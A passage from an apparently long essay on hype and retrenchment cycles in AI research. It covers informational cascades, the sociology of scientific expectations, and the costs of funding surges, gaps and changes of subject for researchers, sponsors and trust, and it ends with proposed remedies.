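Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, explained how this reliance can lead a whole group to the wrong conclusion even if everyone reasons well. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice is to copy the people before them and ignore their own evidence.

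Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to join a subfield. Joining is worthwhile if the subfield will succeed, and the odds of success start out even. Each researcher runs one small pilot experiment that is right two times in three, so a favourable result doubles the odds of success and an unfavourable one halves them. Each can see what earlier researchers chose but not what their experiments showed.

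1. The first researcher gets an unfavourable signal and stays out.
2. The second sees this and can work out what the signal was. With another unfavourable signal, the second stays out too. With a favourable one, the two signals cancel and the second tosses a coin.
3. The third gets a favourable signal but has seen two people stay out. If both had unfavourable signals, the odds are 1 × ½ × ½ × 2 = ½, which is a one in three chance of success. The third therefore stays out.
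4. The fourth knows that the third would have stayed out with either signal, so the third's choice contains no news. The fourth is in the same position as the third and also stays out, as does everyone later.

The third researcher can't be sure that the second had an unfavourable signal, because the second may have tossed a coin. Allowing for this raises the chance of success to four in nine, which is still below half, so the third makes the same choice.

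With these numbers, a cascade starts within four decisions about 95 percent of the time. The crowd settles on the wrong choice 29 percent of the time. A single researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33 percent of the time, so a crowd of thousands hardly does better than one person. If 101 researchers pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time.

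In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the idea of information cascades by having students guess in turn which of two urns an experimenter was drawing from. Students often followed the earlier guesses instead of their own evidence, and some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn.

A leader can influence such a crowd without knowing much more than anyone else. Suppose the first person to decide is right 70 percent of the time and stays out, which puts the odds of success at 3 to 7. A newcomer with a favourable signal doubles those odds to 6 to 7, a 46 percent chance, and so stays out too. Everyone after that does the same, and the whole subfield depends on one opinion that is wrong 30 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that those who decide later would do better if the leader's judgment were slightly less reliable than their own, because the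 second person would then use their own evidence.

A public statement can also break up a boom. If the first two researchers joined, their choices put the odds at 5 to 2 in favour, again allowing for a coin toss. An unfavourable private signal halves those odds to 5 to 4 for a later researcher, who still joins. But if a leader also announces an unfavourable result, even one no more reliable than a private signal, the odds for that researcher fall to 5 to 8, a 38 percent chance, and the researcher stays out. This holds even if thousands of people have already joined, because those who only copied others added no information. In this example, an unfavourable public signal is enough to keep that researcher out if such signals are right more than about 56 percent of the time.

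The announcement doesn't end the boom by itself. A researcher whose own evidence is favourable still estimates a 71 percent chance of success and joins. The announcement only makes people rely on their own evidence again, so the subfield shrinks if many of them had private doubts and recovers if few did. After DeepMind's team gave up on full understanding, Gao and Cammarata kept pursuing it, each pointing to new evidence of their own.

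Experience can break a cascade in the same way. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a New Mexico village where farmers began planting a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old variety. By 1947, 60 percent of the 84 growers had adopted it. Two years later, only 3 percent were still planting it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

### Where research differs from the model

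The simple model assumes that people decide once, in a fixed order that everyone knows. They see one another's choices but not the reasons for them. Their signals are independent and equally reliable, and everyone gains the same amount from success, however many others join. The subfield's prospects are fixed from the start. Research departs from all of these assumptions to some degree.

The most important departure from the basic cascade model is that researchers publish their reasons. If everyone can see the earlier signals, a long enough run of contrary results will reverse the crowd's choice. Even occasional publication helps a great deal. With signals that are right three times in four, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time if nobody publishes anything, and 98 percent of the time if about ten signals become public.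 A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), also stresses that learning from others can pool information efficiently as well as block it.

The published record is incomplete, however. MIRI kept its 2017 research private, and Carlini complained that conferences seldom accept negative results. When failures go unpublished, outsiders see only that people have left, which is close to what the model assumes.

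Researchers' evidence also overlaps. A hundred people who became excited by the same demonstration share one piece of evidence, and counting them as a hundred independent judges makes the case look far stronger than it is. Researchers also choose when to act. Well-informed people have the least to gain by waiting, so they may well go first, and that order produces the least reliable cascades.

Other factors make a crowd harder to shift. A large subfield offers jobs, shared software and reviewers who understand the work, so joining can make sense even for someone who privately doubts its goal. These benefits grow as more people join, whereas a crowd that is only copying is no better informed at ten thousand people than at ten. Reputation has a similar effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention earlier work in which a manager copies a colleague to look capable. A researcher may likewise prefer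 to fail alongside others, because failing alone looks like bad judgement.

Finally, the model does not allow for self-fulfilling forecasts. A subfield's prospects depend on who stays in it. If a promising subfield loses its best people, it may fail for that reason, and the pessimists will seem to have been right.

A clear cascade is hard to find in the AI cases. It would require people who had good evidence in a subfield's favour but left because others had left. Widrow and Nilsson left because of what they had learned from their own work. The best candidates are the students who avoided neural networks in the 1970s because they believed Minsky and Papert had proved them useless, though some may simply have gone where the grants were. The model shows how a weak statement could have a large effect, but it isn't evidence that this happened in AI.

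### Promises and obligations

The cascade model also doesn't cover where the promise came from or what people gave in return for it. The sociology of expectations covers both. Harro van Lente, a scholar of technology, described its basic process in 1993. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a journal issue on the subject.

Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe what Van Lente called a promise-requirement cycle. It begins with a vague promise about a possible world. Sponsors and researchers turn this into specific requirements, which justify a protected space with its own funding and projects. They then compare the results with the promise, and the cycle repeats. The gap between results and promise may or may not narrow each time, and expectations can suddenly lose their power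 to attract and coordinate people, which Borup and Konrad call a hype-disappointment cycle. Expectations can grow again afterwards, sometimes with almost the same content.

DARPA's Strategic Computing program followed this course closely. The promise was a machine that could reason like an expert. DARPA turned that promise into targets for how many rules the system should have and how fast it should process them, and it paid for a general tool. The tool fell short of expectations, and the program's budget shrank.

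A promise therefore commits people as well as attracting them. *Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich, 2017) quotes a founding article of the approach on how expectations build "mutually binding obligations and agendas". Students, sponsors and employers plan around a leader's ambition, so revising it means withdrawing from an arrangement with them, which is a bigger step than correcting a forecast. This may be why many researchers lower their aims without saying so. For example, Hayes-Roth's forecasts for rule-based systems simply became more modest from one edition of an encyclopedia to the next.

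Joly argues in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that a promise can't survive opposition for long unless the specialists closest to the research support it. Non-specialists have few other ways to judge a claim about the future. An insider's revision might therefore matter more than an outsider's attack, and on this view Bar-Hillel should have done more damage than ALPAC. But he was one specialist among many, and the Georgetown group and others still supported the promise. A subfield presumably loses its funding only after most of its specialists stop supporting it, or after one important sponsor comes to believe that they all have.

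Insiders also have doubts more often than public statements suggest. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients. In the early 1990s, a British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Looking back, a researcher said he had never understood why colleagues were so optimistic, and a surgeon blamed a prominent scientist for raising expectations too far.

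Brown and Michael explain this with the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the certainty trough. People who produce knowledge see how uncertain it is, and people committed to a rival approach distrust it. The most confident people are in between, using the knowledge without producing it. Researchers can move between these positions and be cautious in the laboratory but confident when they need investors.

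If MacKenzie is right, when a leading researcher publicly revises their view, colleagues may learn almost nothing new, while funders and students may be surprised a good deal. Many AI researchers admitted their disappointment to Lighthill, who then reported it to the Science Research Council in a form it could act on.

The interviews are weak evidence for this. They come from a small group speaking years later, when it was easy to claim to have had doubts all along. One of the surgeons admitted to speaking with hindsight. The same surgeon expected stem cells to meet fewer obstacles than animal organs had, while a biotechnology researcher predicted that they would meet the same ones. The interviewees had learned different lessons from the same disappointment, and some had moved their hopes to the next field.

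Disappointment also spreads unevenly. In *Technological hype and disappointment*, Bakker and Budde found that excitement about hydrogen fuel cells started a real race to innovate, and that the later disappointment hurt some settings much more than others. This fits AI in the 1970s, when a few elite laboratories lost funding for basic research while membership in the AI group of the main American society multiplied.

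### Revising early, late or never

A leader who revises their view early may be wrong. Bar-Hillel was right about the next few years, but today's language models come much closer to the goal he called unattainable than he thought possible. An early critic also gives up funding that more optimistic colleagues continue to receive, and gets little credit later. Schank predicted the trouble with expert systems about three years ahead, but investors kept investing. Yet an early revision helps other people most, because fewer of them have committed years to the work.

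A leader who waits before speaking has better evidence, but other people lose time and money in the meantime. MIRI had been hiring for and funding its new research for about three years before Soares wrote that the research had largely failed. If a leader waits until most people have left, others learn very little from the statement, since they can already see that the subfield has shrunk and may assume the leader is following the crowd.

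Nanda's team timed its announcement fairly well. It could report its own comparison of SAEs with a baseline and several by other groups, and many researchers were still working on SAEs. The team also had a secure employer that still wanted interpretability research. The head of a small laboratory whose grant names the old goal would take a much bigger risk by making the same announcement.

When leaders lose hope in a subfield, other researchers may bear the consequences. At MIRI, for example, the leaders lost hope in agent foundations, but the researchers who had to look for new jobs still believed in it.

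Some leading researchers never publicly revise their views. Widrow moved from neural networks to antennas without announcing that anything had failed, and two decades later he directed DARPA's study of neural networks. Lenat kept Cyc's original goal and found paying customers. Rosenblatt also kept his original goal, but his funding had dwindled by the end of his life.

Brown and Michael say that failed expectations in clinical biotechnology have severely hurt the reputations of institutions and industries. But they think the people who make the promises often escape the consequences, because entrepreneurs gain from high share prices early on and then move to the next field, while investors, patients and public agencies bear the later losses. Joly adds that the popular "hype cycle" chart, in which every technology passes through a trough of disillusionment, makes disappointment look inevitable,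 so nobody has to answer for it.

This evidence comes from individual cases and interviews, and people whose careers ended after they revised their position are harder to trace than those who prospered. Still, a leader who says nothing and moves to another research topic seems to run the smallest personal risk, which may be why so few retrenchments began with an insider admitting that the goal was out of reach.

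## What the cycles cost in money, careers and trust

A researcher who quietly changes subject may escape the consequences of a failed promise, but sponsors, students and colleagues still bear them. During a boom, sponsors pay for work that leads nowhere and researchers neglect other problems. These should be counted as one loss, because a sponsor who spends $1 million on a failed project loses whatever the money would otherwise have achieved. During a retrenchment, people's skills lose value, useful work stops along with the rest, and sponsors and students become warier. However, the people who leave may find better problems, which would offset some of these losses.

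Machine translation is the easiest case to cost. ALPAC's estimate of government spending on it equals only about eighteen months of the government's ordinary translation bill, and Hutchins considers even that estimate too high. That seems a reasonable price for a gamble that also led to Systran. The retrenchment may have been the greater loss, since substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years, but nobody knows what more money would have achieved on the computers of the 1970s. The claim that AI lost decades by neglecting neural networks depends on a similar guess.

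Expert systems cost far more, and much of the money was private, though a few buyers, such as Digital, probably recovered what they spent.

Work that people didn't do during a boom is harder to observe. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language. The interviewees described a cycle that repeats every few years. After an important paper, many people apply its method to one task after another. Once the easy applications run out, researchers examine the method's flaws, and eventually someone finds a new one. One interviewee complained that "everybody collapses on this one approach" and abandons everything else. Another knew linguists who had left because the focus on machine learning alienated them.

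But the interviewees also thought the early rush was useful, because it showed where a method works and which obvious ideas fail. Some of the work that looks wasted in a boom therefore helps researchers learn this. The interviews don't show how much good work went undone.

### The cost of changing subject

In an invented example, 100 researchers who each cost $200,000 a year spend six months retraining. The move costs $10 million, not counting any loss in the quality of their work. If their old work was worth what it cost and their new work is worth 10 percent more, the gain is $2 million a year, and the move pays for itself after five years. If the new work is worth 50 percent more, it takes one year.

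Quality may well fall too. A large study of science and technology found a "pivot penalty", meaning that research has less impact the further scientists move from their past focus. A reviewer of an early version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised its data but thought it had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also suggested other explanations for the penalty, including changes in what journals prefer and the timing of rewards. Work in an unfamiliar area can take longer to win recognition, so a study that counts citations too early would make a change of subject look worse than it was.

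Lost expertise can't be the whole explanation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a similar penalty among applicants to doctoral programmes, who had little expertise or reputation to lose. Applicants who wanted to change discipline were less likely to get in. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the penalty at admission, so part of the problem may be that evaluators find outsiders hard to judge.

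The best evidence from AI gives a different picture. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, to see what happened after neural networks took over the field. For each year, they used a language model to score, from 0 to 100, how similar each researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones. They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against those of other papers at the same conference that year.

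After 2013, researchers whose work was 10 points more similar to their earlier papers published about 0.28 more papers a year, but their papers ranked 1.77 percentile points lower. The difference in rank was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. The most productive researchers changed their research least, perhaps because they had the most output to lose.

These findings are associations, and the effect on impact is small. When Bao and colleagues instead matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the ones who stayed closer to their old work again published more, but their papers ranked only about one point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The declining popularity of old topics explained about a fifth of the main result. The people who dropped out of these conferences tended to be junior and to have published less. If the shift ended any careers, it most likely ended theirs,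 but the study provides little information about them.

Bao and colleagues' result is consistent with the pivot penalty because it covers an unusual period, when a much better method had just appeared. Someone who left machine translation in 1966 had no such method to move to within the subject. So the gain from leaving a subfield depends heavily on the alternatives available at the time.

Funders who want scientists to change direction have to pay for it. The economist Kyle Myers studied how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered money for particular topics. In the abstract of his working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he writes that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", requires four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year.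 In the abstract of the published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers omits this figure but still describes the switching costs as large. He adds that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

The $1 million is the amount a funder has to offer a researcher to change subject. Most of it still pays for research, so it doesn't measure what society loses from the change. The amount is probably lower in AI, because an AI researcher can often keep the same mathematics and computers, while a biologist may need new animals, equipment and staff. Coding agents have made some moves even easier, as Vibecheck's success in the verification competition suggests. But researchers who need a great deal of computing power can't move without a sponsor who will pay for it.

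### When money surges and stops

A subfield can suffer from how fast its funding changes as well as from how much it gets. Between 1998 and 2003 the US government nearly doubled the NIH's budget, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, and then almost froze it. Inflation cut the budget's real value by 6.6 percent between 2004 and 2007. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Freeman and Van Reenen used the episode to warn about sudden growth in funding.

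A model that economists use for investment in machines can explain why research jobs become scarce after a boom. Suppose a subfield has 1,000 researchers, of whom 5 percent leave each year, and its sponsors want 1,500 within five years, which means adding 100 people a year. In the last year of growth it hires 170, of whom 70 replace people who have left. The year after, it needs only 75, all of them replacements. Openings have fallen by more than half, although nobody has cut the budget, just as students who began a doctorate at the height of the boom are finishing.

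Something similar happened in biomedicine. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account by the same two economists in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the NIH made 20 percent fewer new awards in 2006 than in 2003, while applications grew. By 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for every award they won. The NIH also cut the number of lead researchers in its own laboratories by 9 percent. While the NIH budget was doubling, the number of American biomedical papers had kept rising at roughly its old pace. The two economists had no comparison case, and they accept that it is hard to tell whether slower budget growth would have produced more.

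In biomedicine, the losses fell mostly on young researchers, as they did in AI after the expert-systems boom. AI has more sources of money than biomedicine did, including companies and investors, so one sponsor's decision matters less to the field as a whole. But a small subfield that depends on one or two donors can be more vulnerable to such a decision.

Even short gaps in funding do damage. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied only successful renewals of the NIH's main research grant, which lasts four or five years. Between 2005 and 2018, the money arrived more than 30 days late in over a fifth of these renewals, and the researchers used tax records to track what happened to the people the grants had paid. The design is good because the laboratories with late money had passed the same review as the others.

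In laboratories with only one such grant, a delay made people 3 percentage points, or about 40 percent, more likely to stop working in the United States. The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. About half the people who stopped working there appear to have left the country, and most of those affected published much less afterwards. People who kept working in the United States earned 20 percent less than those in laboratories whose money came on time. Delays had no measurable effect on whether professors kept working. Delays also had no measurable effect on people in laboratories with more than one of these grants, presumably because the other grants covered salaries in the meantime.

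A gap of a month or two would probably cost an AI researcher less in earnings, since companies hire many people with these skills. The research can still suffer, as Demski's did while he looked for funding after leaving MIRI.

Bad timing early in a career can also have lasting effects. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026) cites a 2018 study of recent PhDs whose grant proposals received almost identical review scores. Over the next eight years, those who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much further funding as those who narrowly missed. They were more likely to become full professors, too. If this holds in AI, a student who finishes in the year a subfield loses favour could be worse off for a decade than an equally good student who finished two years earlier.

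### When a leading scientist goes

Colleagues often depend on a subfield's leader, but the leader can also keep other people out. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while active in research. They compared 3,076 small subfields that had lost one of these scientists with about 31,000 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

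After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. Everyone else published 8.6 percent more, which made up for the loss within five years. Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been unwilling to challenge a famous scientist in that person's own subject. The stars had seldom kept them out by controlling grants or journals, but fewer outsiders came in where the star's close colleagues had such control.

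Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying these results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, and AI provides a counterexample. When Rosenblatt died, outsiders did not rush into perceptron research, because his reputation had not been keeping them away. The Superalignment team also fared worse after Sutskever left.

Another difference is that a leader who gives up on a goal discourages outsiders as well as colleagues, while a scientist's death gives nobody reason to think the research was hopeless. The life-science result therefore probably applies best to leaders who leave for reasons unrelated to the research. It also suggests that a subfield can survive losing a leader if others can get funding and still think the problem is worth solving.

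### Lost trust and the label "AI"

Retractions, in which a journal or the researchers withdraw a published paper, can be used to measure how far distrust spreads. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied 1,104 of them in biomedicine. They compared citations of other papers on the same subjects, published before the retraction, with citations of papers published alongside those in the same journals. The related papers lost about 6 percent of their yearly citations on average, though the size of the loss depended on what had gone wrong with the retracted paper.

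| Type of retraction | Change in citations to related papers |
|---|---|
| The findings still stood (for example, a journal printed a paper twice) | No clear change |
| The findings were in doubt | −8.7% |
| The findings were invalid | −6.2% |
| Invalid, because of deliberate deception | −7.8% |
| Invalid, with no sign of deception | No decline on average |
| Invalid, in a fast-growing field | −14.4% |
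| Invalid, in other fields | −3.4% |

Fewer people worked on these subjects afterwards. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that the number of new related papers fell by about 27 percent and NIH funding by about 74 percent, compared with similar subjects. The funding estimate partly reflects the fall in papers, because they counted a grant only if it led to a related paper within three years. Neither papers nor funding had recovered ten years later.

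Part of the reason may be that researchers worried about their reputations. After the retractions, university scientists cited related papers less, but scientists at companies hardly changed their behaviour. If the retractions had simply shown that a subject was unpromising, companies would probably have lost interest too.

The failures in AI were mostly honest. ALPAC did not accuse anyone of faking translations, and Smith and colleagues did not withdraw their work on sparse autoencoders. On this evidence, neighbouring research should have suffered little, but booms happen in fast-growing fields, where the losses after a retraction were about four times as large. Sponsors might also treat a wildly exaggerated promise more like a deception than a mistake. The comparison is loose because a "field" in the retraction study is a cluster of about 60 papers, far smaller than expert systems or interpretability.

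AI researchers behaved as if their label had become a liability. At least one large company was already avoiding the term in 1984, and many researchers later chose names such as informatics or machine learning. In 2000, the NIPS organisers noticed that papers with "neural networks" in the title had a lower acceptance rate, which is the closest thing to a measurement of such a liability.

None of this proves that the label itself lost anyone funding or a place at a conference. The papers with "neural networks" in their titles may have been weaker, or reviewers may have disliked the method whatever it was called. "Machine learning" also described much of the new work more accurately than "AI" did. A proper test would be to submit the same proposal under two different labels.

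A research group that renames its work may protect itself but hurt the groups that keep the old name. If successful work takes a new name and failures keep the old one, people come to associate the old name with things that don't work. Outsiders would then judge AI by its failures, even though much of it was running unnoticed inside larger software systems.

There is some evidence that the failure of expert systems hurt other AI research. The cuts to AI and robotics in Jack Schwartz's office at DARPA were several times larger than the cut to its expert systems programme, so most of the cuts must have fallen on other subfields. But Schwartz's general scepticism and the pressure on DARPA's whole budget also contributed to the cuts.

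Other subfields gained, as speech recognition and neural networks did under Schwartz and symbolic AI did when researchers left perceptrons in the 1960s. Sponsors who lose faith in one approach often fund its competitor, at least if they still want the result. A subfield is in more danger when sponsors can't tell it apart from the one that failed, as Pierce feared would happen to computational linguistics after the ALPAC report.

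### Remedies

Money to cover funding gaps is the remedy with the best evidence. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each grant, which universities would save and use to support researchers when funding levels off. Tham and colleagues found that delays did no measurable harm to people in laboratories with a second grant, so a reserve would probably help, although they did not test one. The reserve might have to pay out quickly, since gaps of over 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. A sponsor closing an AI programme could pay people for another six months or a year while they finish their work and look for something else. In the illustration above, six months' pay for 100 researchers costs $10 million, which is a lot for a small charity but little for a large AI company.

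Freeman and Van Reenen also recommend that governments increase spending smoothly and stop aiming to double it by a certain date. They would favor younger researchers over equally good older ones, because the young have longer to use what they learn. Smooth growth would have suited AI in 1984, when one complaint was that DARPA had too few researchers to give its money to. It is harder to arrange when the money comes from competing companies, and investors who expect a boom have good reason to invest early.

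Staged grants limit how much a funder loses when a project fails. DARPA did something similar with neural networks in the late 1980s. A study had led to a proposal for a $390 million programme over eight years, but DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months. Suppose the full programme had a one in four chance of succeeding, and the smaller one could reliably show whether it would. DARPA would then expect to spend $33 million plus a quarter of the remaining $357 million, or about $122 million.

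No early test is that reliable. Neural networks would have failed a 28-month trial at any time in the 1960s, because nobody could train a network with several layers. Funding research in stages also creates more points at which money can run out, and Tham and colleagues found that even researchers who eventually get their renewal can lose staff while they wait. They cite earlier research suggesting that scientists take more risks and explore more when their funding is stable and allows for failure. A sponsor who wants to fund in stages should therefore decide on the next stage well before the current stage's money runs out.

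Early tests against baselines are cheaper, and language research has tried them on a large scale. Senior researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that DARPA once supplied "patient money" without asking for specific results, and that people judged a system by how impressive its demonstration was. Demonstrations could be very misleading, as the Georgetown-IBM one had shown. Shared tests with numerical scores became common from the 1990s. Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, made them a condition of funding and wanted new results every year.

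The interviewees disagreed sharply about the effects. Many thought the tests had brought people together and helped the field drop methods that were elegant but worked badly. Others regretted that ideas got no money if they didn't score well at once, and some blamed this for the neglect of neural networks until about 2011. Nearly all the interviewees now found the tests insufficient, and several complained that researchers chase tiny improvements in the scores. This evidence comes from the memories of 26 people, without a comparison to a field that didn't use tests.

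Both sides could be right, because comparing a method with a baseline shows how well it works now but is much weaker evidence of how well it could work later. DeepMind's comparison of SAEs with linear probes was a good reason for one team to stop investing more in SAEs, but it would have been a poor reason for every sponsor to stop at once. A bad result against a baseline should slow a subfield's growth rather than close it, especially if a few groups can continue cheaply.

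Published negative results would help people decide when to leave a subfield and what to keep from it. The evidence for this is indirect. Scientists respond to bad news: Azoulay and colleagues found that retracted papers lost about 69 percent of their citations. But the retraction notices often obscured what had gone wrong, and they recommend that journals adopt a standard set of reasons. AI researchers who give up on a goal could do the same by saying which results still hold, which tests the method failed and whether they think someone else should try again. Writing this takes time, and Carlini complained that conferences rarely publish such work. A sponsor could require a final report of this kind as a condition of the grant and pay for the weeks it takes to write.
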